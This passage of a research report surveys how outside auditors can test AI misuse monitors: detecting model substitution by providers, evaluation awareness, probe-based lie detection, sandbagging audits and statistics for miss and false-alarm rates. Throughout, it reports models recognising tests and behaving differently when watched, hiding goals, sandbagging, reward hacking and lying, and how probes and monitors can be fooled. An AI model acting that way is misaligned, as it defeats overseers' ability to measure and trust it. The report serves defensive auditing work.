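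Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the provider which answers the auditor will check. The provider has to answer a much larger set of cases, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method to retrieve a subset of the answers without revealing which ones. A provider that wants to cheat must then falsify many more answers, which raises its risk of being caught. The proof concerns fairness in yes-or-no classifiers, although the team describes the framework as independent of the model and the measure. The method also works only if the provider takes part.

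An earlier study, *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), derived conditions under which no efficient black-box audit can be proof against manipulation. The difficulty grows with the model's capacity, roughly because a flexible enough model can answer the audit's questions correctly and behave differently everywhere else. The study's experiments used models for tabular data, which are far simpler than language models. It recommended giving regulators more than black-box access or requiring certificates from the provider. A doctoral thesis on deceptive providers, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box* (2026), looks for the smallest addition to black-box access that would help auditors. It examines what they gain from having their own labelled data or knowing what type of model the provider uses, and it develops a fingerprint for detecting whether a model has changed after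 the audit.

### Is the service running the model it names?

Researchers have made more progress on a narrower kind of deception, in which a company charges for one model but answers some requests with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compared several ways to detect this from outside. Statistical tests on the text alone detected the substitution despite some evasions but not others, and output probabilities gave stronger guarantees where the service revealed them.

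*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the service with a reference copy that the auditor runs. For each prompt, the auditor generates many answers locally and finds where the service's answer ranks among them. If both are the same model, all ranks should be about equally common. The prompts resemble ordinary traffic so a dishonest provider can't pick them out and send them to the genuine model.

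Honest providers complicate such tests because they also change settings, such as how much randomness goes into choosing the next token (the temperature). *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this. The auditor runs each returned answer through a copy of the named model and calculates how surprising each token was, $s_t$, compared with the surprise the model would expect on average, $H_t$. Dividing the total excess by its standard deviation gives a score for the answer:

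$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Changing the temperature shifts all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce.

API-TAIL's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 apparently honest services running two open models. In 13 of 16 settings, with 200 requests costing less than 16 cents, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that used a substitute model for 10% of its answers. Adapted versions of the rank test and another older method, calibrated in the same way, had no power in the settings where the team compared them. API-TAIL detected none of the 10% substitutions in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model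 served by its developer.

These tests are of limited use for checking a monitor on Claude or Gemini because they require the weights of the named model, which the auditor doesn't have. They also test only the model, while the identity claim covers the probe and its threshold too. A provider could remove the probe without changing the text of any ordinary answer, so the auditor would still need deployment records or proof of what the servers are running.

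### Models that recognise a test

Even if the provider is honest, the model may respond differently to a test than to real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish tests from real use in 746 records. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within months.

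The figures for current models are even higher, though they measure different things. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors are weakening. A Chinese news account of its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

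A model can recognise an evaluation without mentioning it, so counting written mentions gives only a lower bound on recognition. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned them in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and mentioned them in 11%, so recognition rose while mentions fell. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also warns that rates based on written mentions may be unreliable.

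Internal readings can detect some of what outside testing misses. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an Anthropic analysis that found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, and in under 1% of real conversations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. An outsider with black-box access can't produce these figures.

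It is less clear whether recognising a test makes a model's results look too good. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which covert harmful behaviour increased when test awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that its author describes as tentative. Adding one line to tell Claude Fable 5.2 that the task measured its behaviour lowered its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the same line barely affected Fable 5.1.

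OpenAI's results were in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose shifted the results substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially the other way. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction, because the direction of the error depends on the model and on what it thinks the test is about.

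Most of this research concerns whether a model misbehaves on its own initiative. For a misuse monitor, the main worry is that the model refuses more often when it recognises a test. If this raises the refusal rate from 90% to 95%, a system with a failed probe stops 99% of the auditor's requests, the same share that a system with a working probe would stop in real use. Realistic tests help. The AI Security Institute's simulated workplace for a coding agent substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. A misuse auditor probably has an easier job, since a stranger's request is simpler to imitate than a whole workplace.

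### The argument over black-box access

The case against relying on outputs took its best-known form in Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They were answering a view with influential backers: while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google had argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave testing of inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Their own argument has roughly six premises:

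1. A model accepts far too many inputs to test, so a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything without further assumptions.
2. Auditors have to choose their inputs, and the choice biases the result. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the answers and leave the flaw.
3. Outsiders can't study the parts of a system separately, including its input and output filters.
4. White-box methods reveal more. Gradients guide the search for failures, further training can bring out hidden abilities, and studying a model's internal workings can give evidence that a failure is absent.
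5. Documents, code and the developer's own test results show auditors where to look.
6. Developers can provide all this without releasing the weights, through special interfaces, secure rooms on site and legal duties of confidentiality.

The paper concludes that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that more thorough audits need more access. This conclusion is more modest than the title, and it has held up well.

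Some of the premises matter less for safeguards than they first appear to. Sampling is the ordinary way to measure a provider's miss rate, even though no number of queries can guarantee safety. White-box access doesn't guarantee safety for large models either, as Casper and colleagues accept when they call scaling up a thorough analysis of a model's workings an open challenge. They also concede that some black-box attacks on language models compete with white-box ones and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. The UK testers' success in getting past every system supports them on that point. They reply that white-box methods find different failures, which is a good reason to use both.

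The premise about separate parts is the strongest argument for giving white-box access to an auditor of monitors, because it raises the attribution problem of telling which part of the system produced a result. But the auditor doesn't always need white-box access to solve that problem, since being able to turn the monitor off or see what it flags would be enough.

Test awareness has since become a reason for the argument, though it hardly figured in it in 2024. Apollo Research (2026) expects test awareness to become harder to detect as models get better at hiding it. The company had already encountered it in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage from the model's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model openly recognised the tests so often that the company didn't think they provided much evidence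 about its alignment.

### Which of the six claims an outsider can settle

The table assumes an auditor with ordinary accounts and no help from the provider.

| Claim | Could outside tests disprove it? | Could they confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor exists | No, because a silent monitor leaves no trace | No, because another safeguard may explain a refusal |
| Coverage | Partly, if one public route answers what the others refuse | No |
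| Accuracy | Yes, if the provider says it refuses everything it flags and too many requests get answers | Only for the product as a whole, on the kinds of input tested |
| Identity | Sometimes, if the product's behaviour changes or the named model's weights are public | No |
| Response | Only jointly with accuracy: an answered request means a missed flag or an ignored one | No, because the outsider can't see which requests the monitor flagged |
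| Persistence | Yes, if refusals decline when the auditor repeats the tests | No, because the next update may change the result |

Outside testers are most useful for checking whether a safeguard stays in place over time. Sending a fixed set of requests every week costs little, and several groups can do it separately, which makes the tests harder for a provider to recognise. If a product begins to answer requests that it used to refuse, the testers can date the change to within a week and ask the provider what it altered.

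## How much seeing activations improves an audit

Each additional level of access exposes the provider to some risk, so an auditor who asks for activations should know how much they would help. The best measurements come from a November 2026 study in which Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's access, data and computing power together. Activations helped a lot in some audits and hardly at all in others.

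### How the experiment worked

The simulated auditor is a small neural network, which the team calls a probe. It is the auditor's own tool, not the provider's monitor. The researchers chose tasks whose answers they already knew, gave the probe a fixed bundle of resources, trained it to audit with them, and tested it on new cases. They did this 64 times for every combination on a grid.

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. At the next level it received the raw score or the token probabilities, and then the activations of the hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. Data meant the number of queries or example transcripts, and computing power meant the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

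Plotting the combinations of access and data that give equally good audits produces a curve. If the curve runs from high access with little data to low access with plenty of data, the auditor can substitute one for the other without making the audit worse. If no amount of extra data brings a low-access audit up to the same quality, data can't replace access. The measured quality is a lower bound, because a better-designed probe might do more with the same access and data.

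### Fairness gaps and false reports

In the fairness task, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs. More queries cut the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger probes, and using a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the classifier's average outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from enough outputs, without deeper access.

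The false-report task gave the opposite result. In this task, the auditor sends a query, but a dishonest developer runs the model on a different input and reports that output. The auditor has to tell these reports from honest ones. To make the fakes hard to spot, the team chose substitute inputs that were close to the real query but that the model put in the opposite class with about the same confidence.

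With only the yes-or-no output, the AUROC stayed near 0.50 however many queries or parameters the auditor had. Adding the raw score raised it by 0.08, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. These gains are averages over all data and computing budgets, including some tiny ones, and together they raise the AUROC to only about 0.7. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and more computing power rarely did.

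A careless developer would be much easier to catch. When the substitute was just the nearest input with the opposite answer, it tended to sit close to the classifier's decision boundary, where raw scores are near zero, so the raw score was enough for almost perfect detection. How much access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how carefully the developer carries out the deception.

### Lies by four language models

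The third task used four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Hidden instructions told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked it whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

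The table shows the largest probe's AUROC, averaged over the four models. The access in each column includes the access in the columns to its left.

| Labelled transcripts | Reply text | Token probabilities | Layer nearest the output | Five more layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 560 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Over the whole grid, the layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each layer after it added 0.01 or less. An auditor with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while an auditor with no layers and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. After the first layer, though, layers and transcripts could replace each other. Six layers with 560 transcripts gave the same 0.98 as one layer with 3,000. If labelling transcripts is expensive, five more layers might be worth asking for even though they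 add little to the best achievable score.

Computing power mattered least. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035, and logistic regression, one of the simplest probes, did about as well as the neural networks.

The results behind these averages vary somewhat between models. For a small probe with 3,000 transcripts, the reply text alone gave an AUROC of 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and full access added 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma. On Mistral, access to deeper layers also kept improving the results, and more data could make up for having no access to layers. Goyal and colleagues warn that an access requirement based on one model may be wrong for another.

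The 0.13 figure may also overstate what activations add, because the text-only probe received little more than a compressed count of the tokens in the question and the reply, without their order. It could not look up whether Bishkek is a city. A real auditor without access to activations would have a capable language model read the transcript, which is a much stronger baseline.

### New kinds of lie

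The probes did much worse on lies unlike the ones in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge of a dangerous fact, picking a wrong answer after the user had stated a harmful purpose, and falsely describing the model's character.

More access sometimes made lie detection worse. When Llama picked wrong answers for users with harmful purposes, the AUROC was 0.41 from the text, 0.57 with token probabilities and 0.49 with all the layers. Access still helped a lot on other lies, such as Qwen's denials of knowledge, where it raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.87. Adding more examples of the original kind of lie lowered the average result on new kinds by 0.015 to 0.028 wherever the probe could see activations. The likely explanation, which Goyal and colleagues also suggest, is that the probes partly learned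 to recognise traces of an instruction to lie, which are absent when a model lies for some other reason.

Detectors that don't read activations also generalize poorly. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge from a transcript whether they had lied. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar lies, but it reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on unfamiliar ones. Larger models with no special training often did better. The weakness seems to come from training on a narrow set of examples, whether the detector reads text or activations.

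### When the text already gives the answer

Activations add much less to an audit when the black-box detector is strong. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build lie detectors, with one leaderboard for black-box methods and another for methods that could also use the model's internals. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, had a small trusted model answer each question itself and then check the suspect model's reply claim by claim. This gave an AUROC of 0.926 on the validation data, and adding internal signals raised it to 0.945. The team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day scored about 0.95 without internals and 0.97 with them, so both teams gained about 0.02.

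EleutherAI also tested five linear probes, and each scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. An auditor who relied on a probe on such a dataset without checking it on known cases would do worse than by guessing.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found the same small margin in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts to catch AI agents that secretly pursued a second task alongside the one the user had set. On one set of scenarios, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On another, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The low running cost of probes matters much less to an auditor checking a few thousand cases than to a provider screening all its traffic.

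Activations were necessary in another test from the same paper. Two models each denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form, so a monitor that read only text couldn't tell which model was lying. A probe on the activations told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a false alarm rate of 3%.

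*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same distinction in its review of earlier work, reporting that white-box access helps less than hoped when the transcript is already enough to determine the answer. It also describes a useful measure of the difference, the black-to-white boost. The researcher runs a monitor on the text alone, runs it again with the probe's scores added, and compares the results. This is fairer than comparing a probe with a weak text classifier, because it measures what the activations add to a method the auditor would have used anyway.

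A poor probe may miss a lie even when only activations could reveal it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 models trained to hide something they believed, such as the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, where guessing scores 0.5. Detectors using activations or token probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained lies. A language model that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team had used the same reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs.

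Hollinsworth and colleagues report that probes are highly effective in the hidden-goal setting where Cooney's team had found them ineffective. Hollinsworth's team used much more varied training data, and their probes read six layers. So the activations probably contained the signal and the earlier probes failed to extract it. A negative result from a single probe is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

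### Investigations of a whole model

Judging one reply at a time is a narrow task, and an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in 2025 with an auditing game, in which teams searched a model for an objective its trainers had hidden. The objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to the model's ordinary interface did not.

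The result favours deeper access, but it doesn't show how much the activations helped, because the successful team also had the training data. The comparison also included only one black-box team, which may have been unlucky.

To make the test repeatable, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations, and not to confess to it. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model, and with ordinary chat it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. They used a second model to write many varied prompts, and some let the investigator write the opening words of the target's reply or make the target write the user's side of the conversation.

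White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than plain chat on the models most strongly trained not to confess. Steering models towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because it produced false confessions that the investigator then pursued.

Some of this reflects the investigator's limitations. In a model that cheated on coding tests, a tool that breaks activations down into readable features pointed to competitive programming and its input formats, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have used the clue. "Black-box" access here also includes control over the exact text that the model continues, which an ordinary chat app doesn't offer. An auditor may need the provider's permission for that too, though it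 is a smaller request than access to activations.

Human auditors with full access have also struggled. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had the weights of five models and tried to identify which were sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities. After 160 person-hours, without permission to train the models or use gradients, the team had classified only one correctly. It had cleared one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

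The activations contained better evidence than the auditors used. A probe correctly indicated deception in a sandbagging model, and relying more on the probes would have somewhat improved the auditors' predictions. But the probes also raised false alarms on harmless models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The auditors had full access to the models' internals but too few cases with known answers to tell a good probe from a bad one.

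### When one layer is enough

Goyal and colleagues didn't audit a deployed safeguard in any of their tasks. They used small synthetic classifiers for the fairness and false-report tasks, and benchmark transcripts for the lie task. The exact figures won't carry over to a monitor on Claude or Gemini, but some of the reasons for them should still apply.

A miss rate, like a fairness gap, is calculated by averaging over outputs. If the flags an auditor sees are truthful, another thousand labelled requests will therefore usually improve the audit more than activations from another layer. Activations are also unlikely to be much better than text for deciding whether a request is harmful, since a request for help with a nerve agent is usually recognizable from its wording, unlike a model's lie about a hidden goal.

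The false-report task is the closest to a safeguard audit because it concerns whether the provider is reporting honestly. A provider that wanted a better result could run its monitor on a blunter version of the auditor's request and return that score. An auditor who saw only flags would be unlikely to notice. Recomputing the score from the activations would prove only that the score matches them, because the activations might also have come from the blunter request.

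Layers nearer the input should help with that, since they helped in the experiment and stay closer to the original words. It is uncertain how much they would help, because the experimental auditor learned from about 1,050 similar classifiers with known honest and false reports, and nobody has a comparable collection of frontier models. The experiment also didn't test a provider that runs a stricter monitor on the correct request, which would produce genuine activations.

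One layer is therefore enough to recompute the score of a probe that reads only that layer, provided the auditor has another reason to believe the activations are genuine. It may also be enough to train a second detector on familiar attacks. Goyal and colleagues always started from the output end, so they did not test a middle layer alone, although many monitors read from middle layers. They also reported AUROCs rather than catch rates at the low false alarm rates a provider needs.

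An auditor needs activations from more than one layer to check a probe like Anthropic's, which reads every layer, or to audit a provider that might substitute one request for another. Extra layers may not help much with unfamiliar attacks, and collecting examples of those attacks would probably help more. In the lie task, 100 transcripts of the right kind and a single layer gave an AUROC of 0.92, while 3,000 transcripts of the wrong kind and six layers gave 0.67.

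## How to test a monitor through its scores and activations

An auditor who can send texts to a provider's monitor and see each score can measure the monitor's miss rate and false alarm rate, provided the auditor settles most details of the test before seeing any results. Access to activations then helps the auditor find out why the monitor makes mistakes.

### Fixing the claim and the threshold

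The auditor first turns the provider's claim into one that a test could disprove. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers restate their usage policies as requirements for safeguards, and name the attackers and assumptions they have in mind. A requirement for a monitor also needs numbers, as in "The monitor flags at least 90% of English requests for help with a cyberattack and at most 0.2% of ordinary requests." Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set such measures and criteria themselves. Otherwise, a provider could pick the ones on which its monitor already does well.

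The provider then discloses the threshold in use, and both sides record it along with the model and monitor versions. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, describes a strict form of this procedure. The tester fixes the threshold using separate data, stores a digital fingerprint of it, runs the test set once and keeps failed runs in the results. The tester also states beforehand what the monitor should predict, when it reads the activations and what counts as one case.

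Whether the auditor measures false alarms per check, per task or per conversation can change the result a great deal. Gao calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per check becomes 40% for a task checked ten times, if the checks are independent. Even a rate of 0.1% per turn becomes about 2% over a conversation of 20 turns. If a flag interrupts a whole conversation, the auditor should measure the false alarm rate per conversation.

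A monitor with a high AUROC can catch nothing at the threshold in use. Gao tested probes on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, while it worked as an agent on tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold chosen in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions. The sample was small, two cases short of Gao's minimum, but 0 out of 38 still suggests that the probe catches fewer than one case in ten at that threshold. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate, had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data.

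### Building the test inputs

The auditor needs harmful requests, ordinary requests, and look-alikes, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The provider must not have seen any of them before the test, and preferably should never read them. At least two people should label each request without knowing its score.

It helps to build the variants from the same core requests. The auditor can send a harmful request by itself, inside a long document, spread over several turns, and in other languages. If the monitor catches one variant less often, the format is the likely cause. Fluent speakers should check that the translations keep the meaning of the original request.

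Auditors also need an equally varied set of harmless requests. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini rarely flagged ordinary short requests but flagged 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) shows how much the choice of look-alikes matters. Schwarz used language models to draft pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, and kept 450 pairs after reviewing each by hand. For example, one request might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. He trained simple probes on five open models using standard datasets and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests.

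On more requests from standard datasets, the AUROCs were 0.996 to 0.999. The probes flagged at most 1.2% of the 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest, a public dataset. On the main set of 70 new pairs, each matched by topic, the AUROCs fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At the same thresholds, the probes flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Three other types of probe flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. A monitor that passes a public test like XSTest may still fail on topic-matched pairs.

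### Running the test and counting errors

The auditor sends the requests in random order while the model, the monitor and the threshold stay unchanged, then records the scores and counts the errors. Each error rate needs a confidence interval, because another sample would have given a slightly different result. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) both recommend the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results in small tests:

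$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of cases, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The textbook interval is unreliable when a rate is near 0 or 1. If a monitor catches 20 of 20 harmful requests, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

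Suppose the monitor catches 460 of 500 harmful requests and flags 20 of 20,000 harmless ones. Its catch rate is 92% (interval 89.3% to 94.1%), and its false alarm rate is 0.1% (interval 0.065% to 0.154%). The test supports the claim that the monitor flags at most 0.2% of ordinary requests, but it doesn't show that the monitor catches at least 90% of harmful ones, because the interval for the catch rate extends slightly below 90%. If the monitor had caught 920 of 1,000, the interval would have been 90.2% to 93.5%, which would support the 90% claim.

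Claims about long inputs, multi-turn conversations and other languages each need their own sample. If the 500 harmful requests include 100 of each of five kinds, catching 92 of one kind gives an interval of 85% to 96% for the catch rate on that kind. An auditor who reports only the combined rate could miss a serious weakness on one kind.

### What the error rates mean for reviewers

Harmful exchanges are rare, so most flags can be wrong even when the false alarm rate is low. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones. The monitor flags 92 of them and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 8% of its flags are right.

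| Share of exchanges that are harmful | True flags per million exchanges | False flags per million exchanges | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 920 | 999 | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 8.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The same monitor produces all three rows, so an auditor can learn little about a monitor from the share of its flags that are right without also knowing how common harmful exchanges are. Sampling error makes that share uncertain too. In the middle row, the interval for the false alarm rate corresponds to about 650 to 1,540 false flags, so between 6% and 12% of flags would be right.

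A provider that banned every flagged user would ban about 11 harmless users for each harmful one, so the flags should go to a second-stage reviewer. Suppose a language model reviews the 1,092 flagged exchanges and upholds 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 83 true flags and 50 false ones, so 62% of the remaining flags are correct. But the whole system now catches only 83% of harmful exchanges, so a provider that quoted the first stage's 92% would overstate its performance.

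The auditor should test the second stage on exchanges that the first stage has flagged. The harmless exchanges in this group are the ones that look most harmful, so a second stage that makes few mistakes on random traffic will probably make many more on them.

### Training a second probe for comparison

An auditor can use scores to measure how often a monitor fails, but not to tell whether a better monitor could catch more attacks using the same activations. To find out, the auditor can train a second probe on the same layer, set it to the same false alarm rate and run both on the same test requests. If the second probe catches more attacks, the problem is probably the provider's training data or probe design. If both miss the same attacks, the auditor can't tell why from this comparison.

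The auditor should also train a classifier on the text alone. Gao points out that the activations are calculated from the text, so in principle they can't contain anything about a request that a perfect reader of the text would miss. If using activations beats the text classifier, the information is therefore easier to extract from the activations, which is useful to know but a more modest finding than information missing from the text. To measure what each kind of access adds, the auditor can train a detector in stages, as Goyal and colleagues did. They trained one part on the model's outputs, froze it, and trained a new part on the next level of access, along with a small component to combine the two.

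Auditors may have few realistic examples of attacks. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples to detect spam and dishonest answers. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than the same number as positives, raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average. In the spam task, doubling the positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 this way made the probes worse. Spam is easy for a language model to recognise, so probes for cyberattack requests may need more examples.

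The provider can train its probe on real traffic, which the auditor may not be able to access. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where a probe would run improved it significantly. An auditor without real traffic could therefore end up with a worse probe than the provider's, even if the provider's has serious flaws.

### Does the monitor respond to wording?

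A probe can do well on a test set by learning which words and sentence patterns usually occur in harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) checked for such shortcuts in several open models. Probes were over 98% accurate on requests like those in their training data. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases were 84% to 100% accurate, so a probe could score well on this data from wording alone.

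They then had a language model replace the harmful part of each request while keeping the structure, so a request for instructions to make a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these new requests as harmless. When they also rephrased the requests to remove the original sentence patterns, the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest prompts.

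Schwarz's probes raised almost no false alarms on the same XSTest prompts, so these figures apply only to particular probes and thresholds. Training data seems to explain much of the problem. When Schwarz trained probes on some of his matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the AUROCs rose to between 0.98 and 0.995. A classifier that used only words and two-word phrases reached 0.955 in the same kind of test, so even carefully matched pairs contain clues in their wording.

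A threshold can also fail on new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes with thresholds set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another public dataset. At their default thresholds, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Relying on clues in the text is a bigger problem for monitors meant to detect a model's hidden behaviour than for misuse monitors. According to *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, removing text that gave away the behaviour lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points in tests on sandbagging, flattery and bias.

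An auditor can run most of these checks with scores alone. The score should fall when the auditor replaces the harmful part of a request with something harmless, and should barely change when they reword the request without changing its meaning.

### An audit of what compliance detectors read

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether the output of rule-violation detectors depends on the rule. It examined activation probes and guard models (separate language models trained to classify text). A typical case pairs a rule that personal data must be deleted within 90 days with a scenario in which a company kept the data for 400 days.

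The team built a probe from about ten labelled pairs for each of 20 regulatory areas and tested it on a small Llama model. Its average AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule, and 0.955 both without any rule and with a rule from a different area. With the rule but no scenario, it fell to 0.563. The probe had learned to recognise scenarios that sound like violations. Results were nearly the same on four larger models.

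The benchmark might have caused this, because a scenario that sounds like a violation usually is one. The team therefore wrote 200 sets of four cases, each combining two rules with two scenarios. In one set, the first rule allows simplified checks on dormant bank accounts below $1,000 for retail customers and below $5,000 for institutions, and the second rule swaps the limits. Both scenarios involve an account with $2,500, but one is retail and the other institutional. Each rule and each scenario appears in one violation and one permitted case, so a detector has to combine the two to do better than guessing.

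| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 6.25% |
| Original probe, on three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe retrained on these cases | 0.67 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 0.54 | 1.0% |
| Language model answering in one token | 0.51 | 0% |
| Same language model reasoning step by step | 0.85 | 74.4% |

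Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard have fixed categories of harm and don't take a rule as input, so they were bound to fail. Latent Policy Guard does take a rule, and it cited the right clause 91% to 95% of the time. But replacing that clause with its permissive counterpart changed the verdict in only 7.1% of cases. An auditor who checked only the citations would have thought the guard was applying the rule.

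The model that reasoned step by step answered only 40 of the 200 sets, which gives an interval of 59% to 85%. This shows that the cases are solvable, but not that a detector has to reason step by step to solve them. All the systems were fairly small, and none was a provider's deployed monitor.

Misuse probes, too, usually learn the provider's policy from training labels rather than from a written rule. The audit is most relevant when a provider claims to enforce distinctions within a topic, such as allowing authorised security tests but not attacks. An auditor could check that claim by comparing the monitor's scores on crossed cases. Sadhu and colleagues describe their probe as better suited to developers monitoring their own models than to outside auditors, because it requires access to activations.

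Their method of choosing baselines for a detector is useful for any audit. They found that a simple word-counting model could solve four of seven public compliance benchmarks without using the rule. A high score on any of those four is therefore poor evidence that a detector applies rules.

### Locating the cause of a failure

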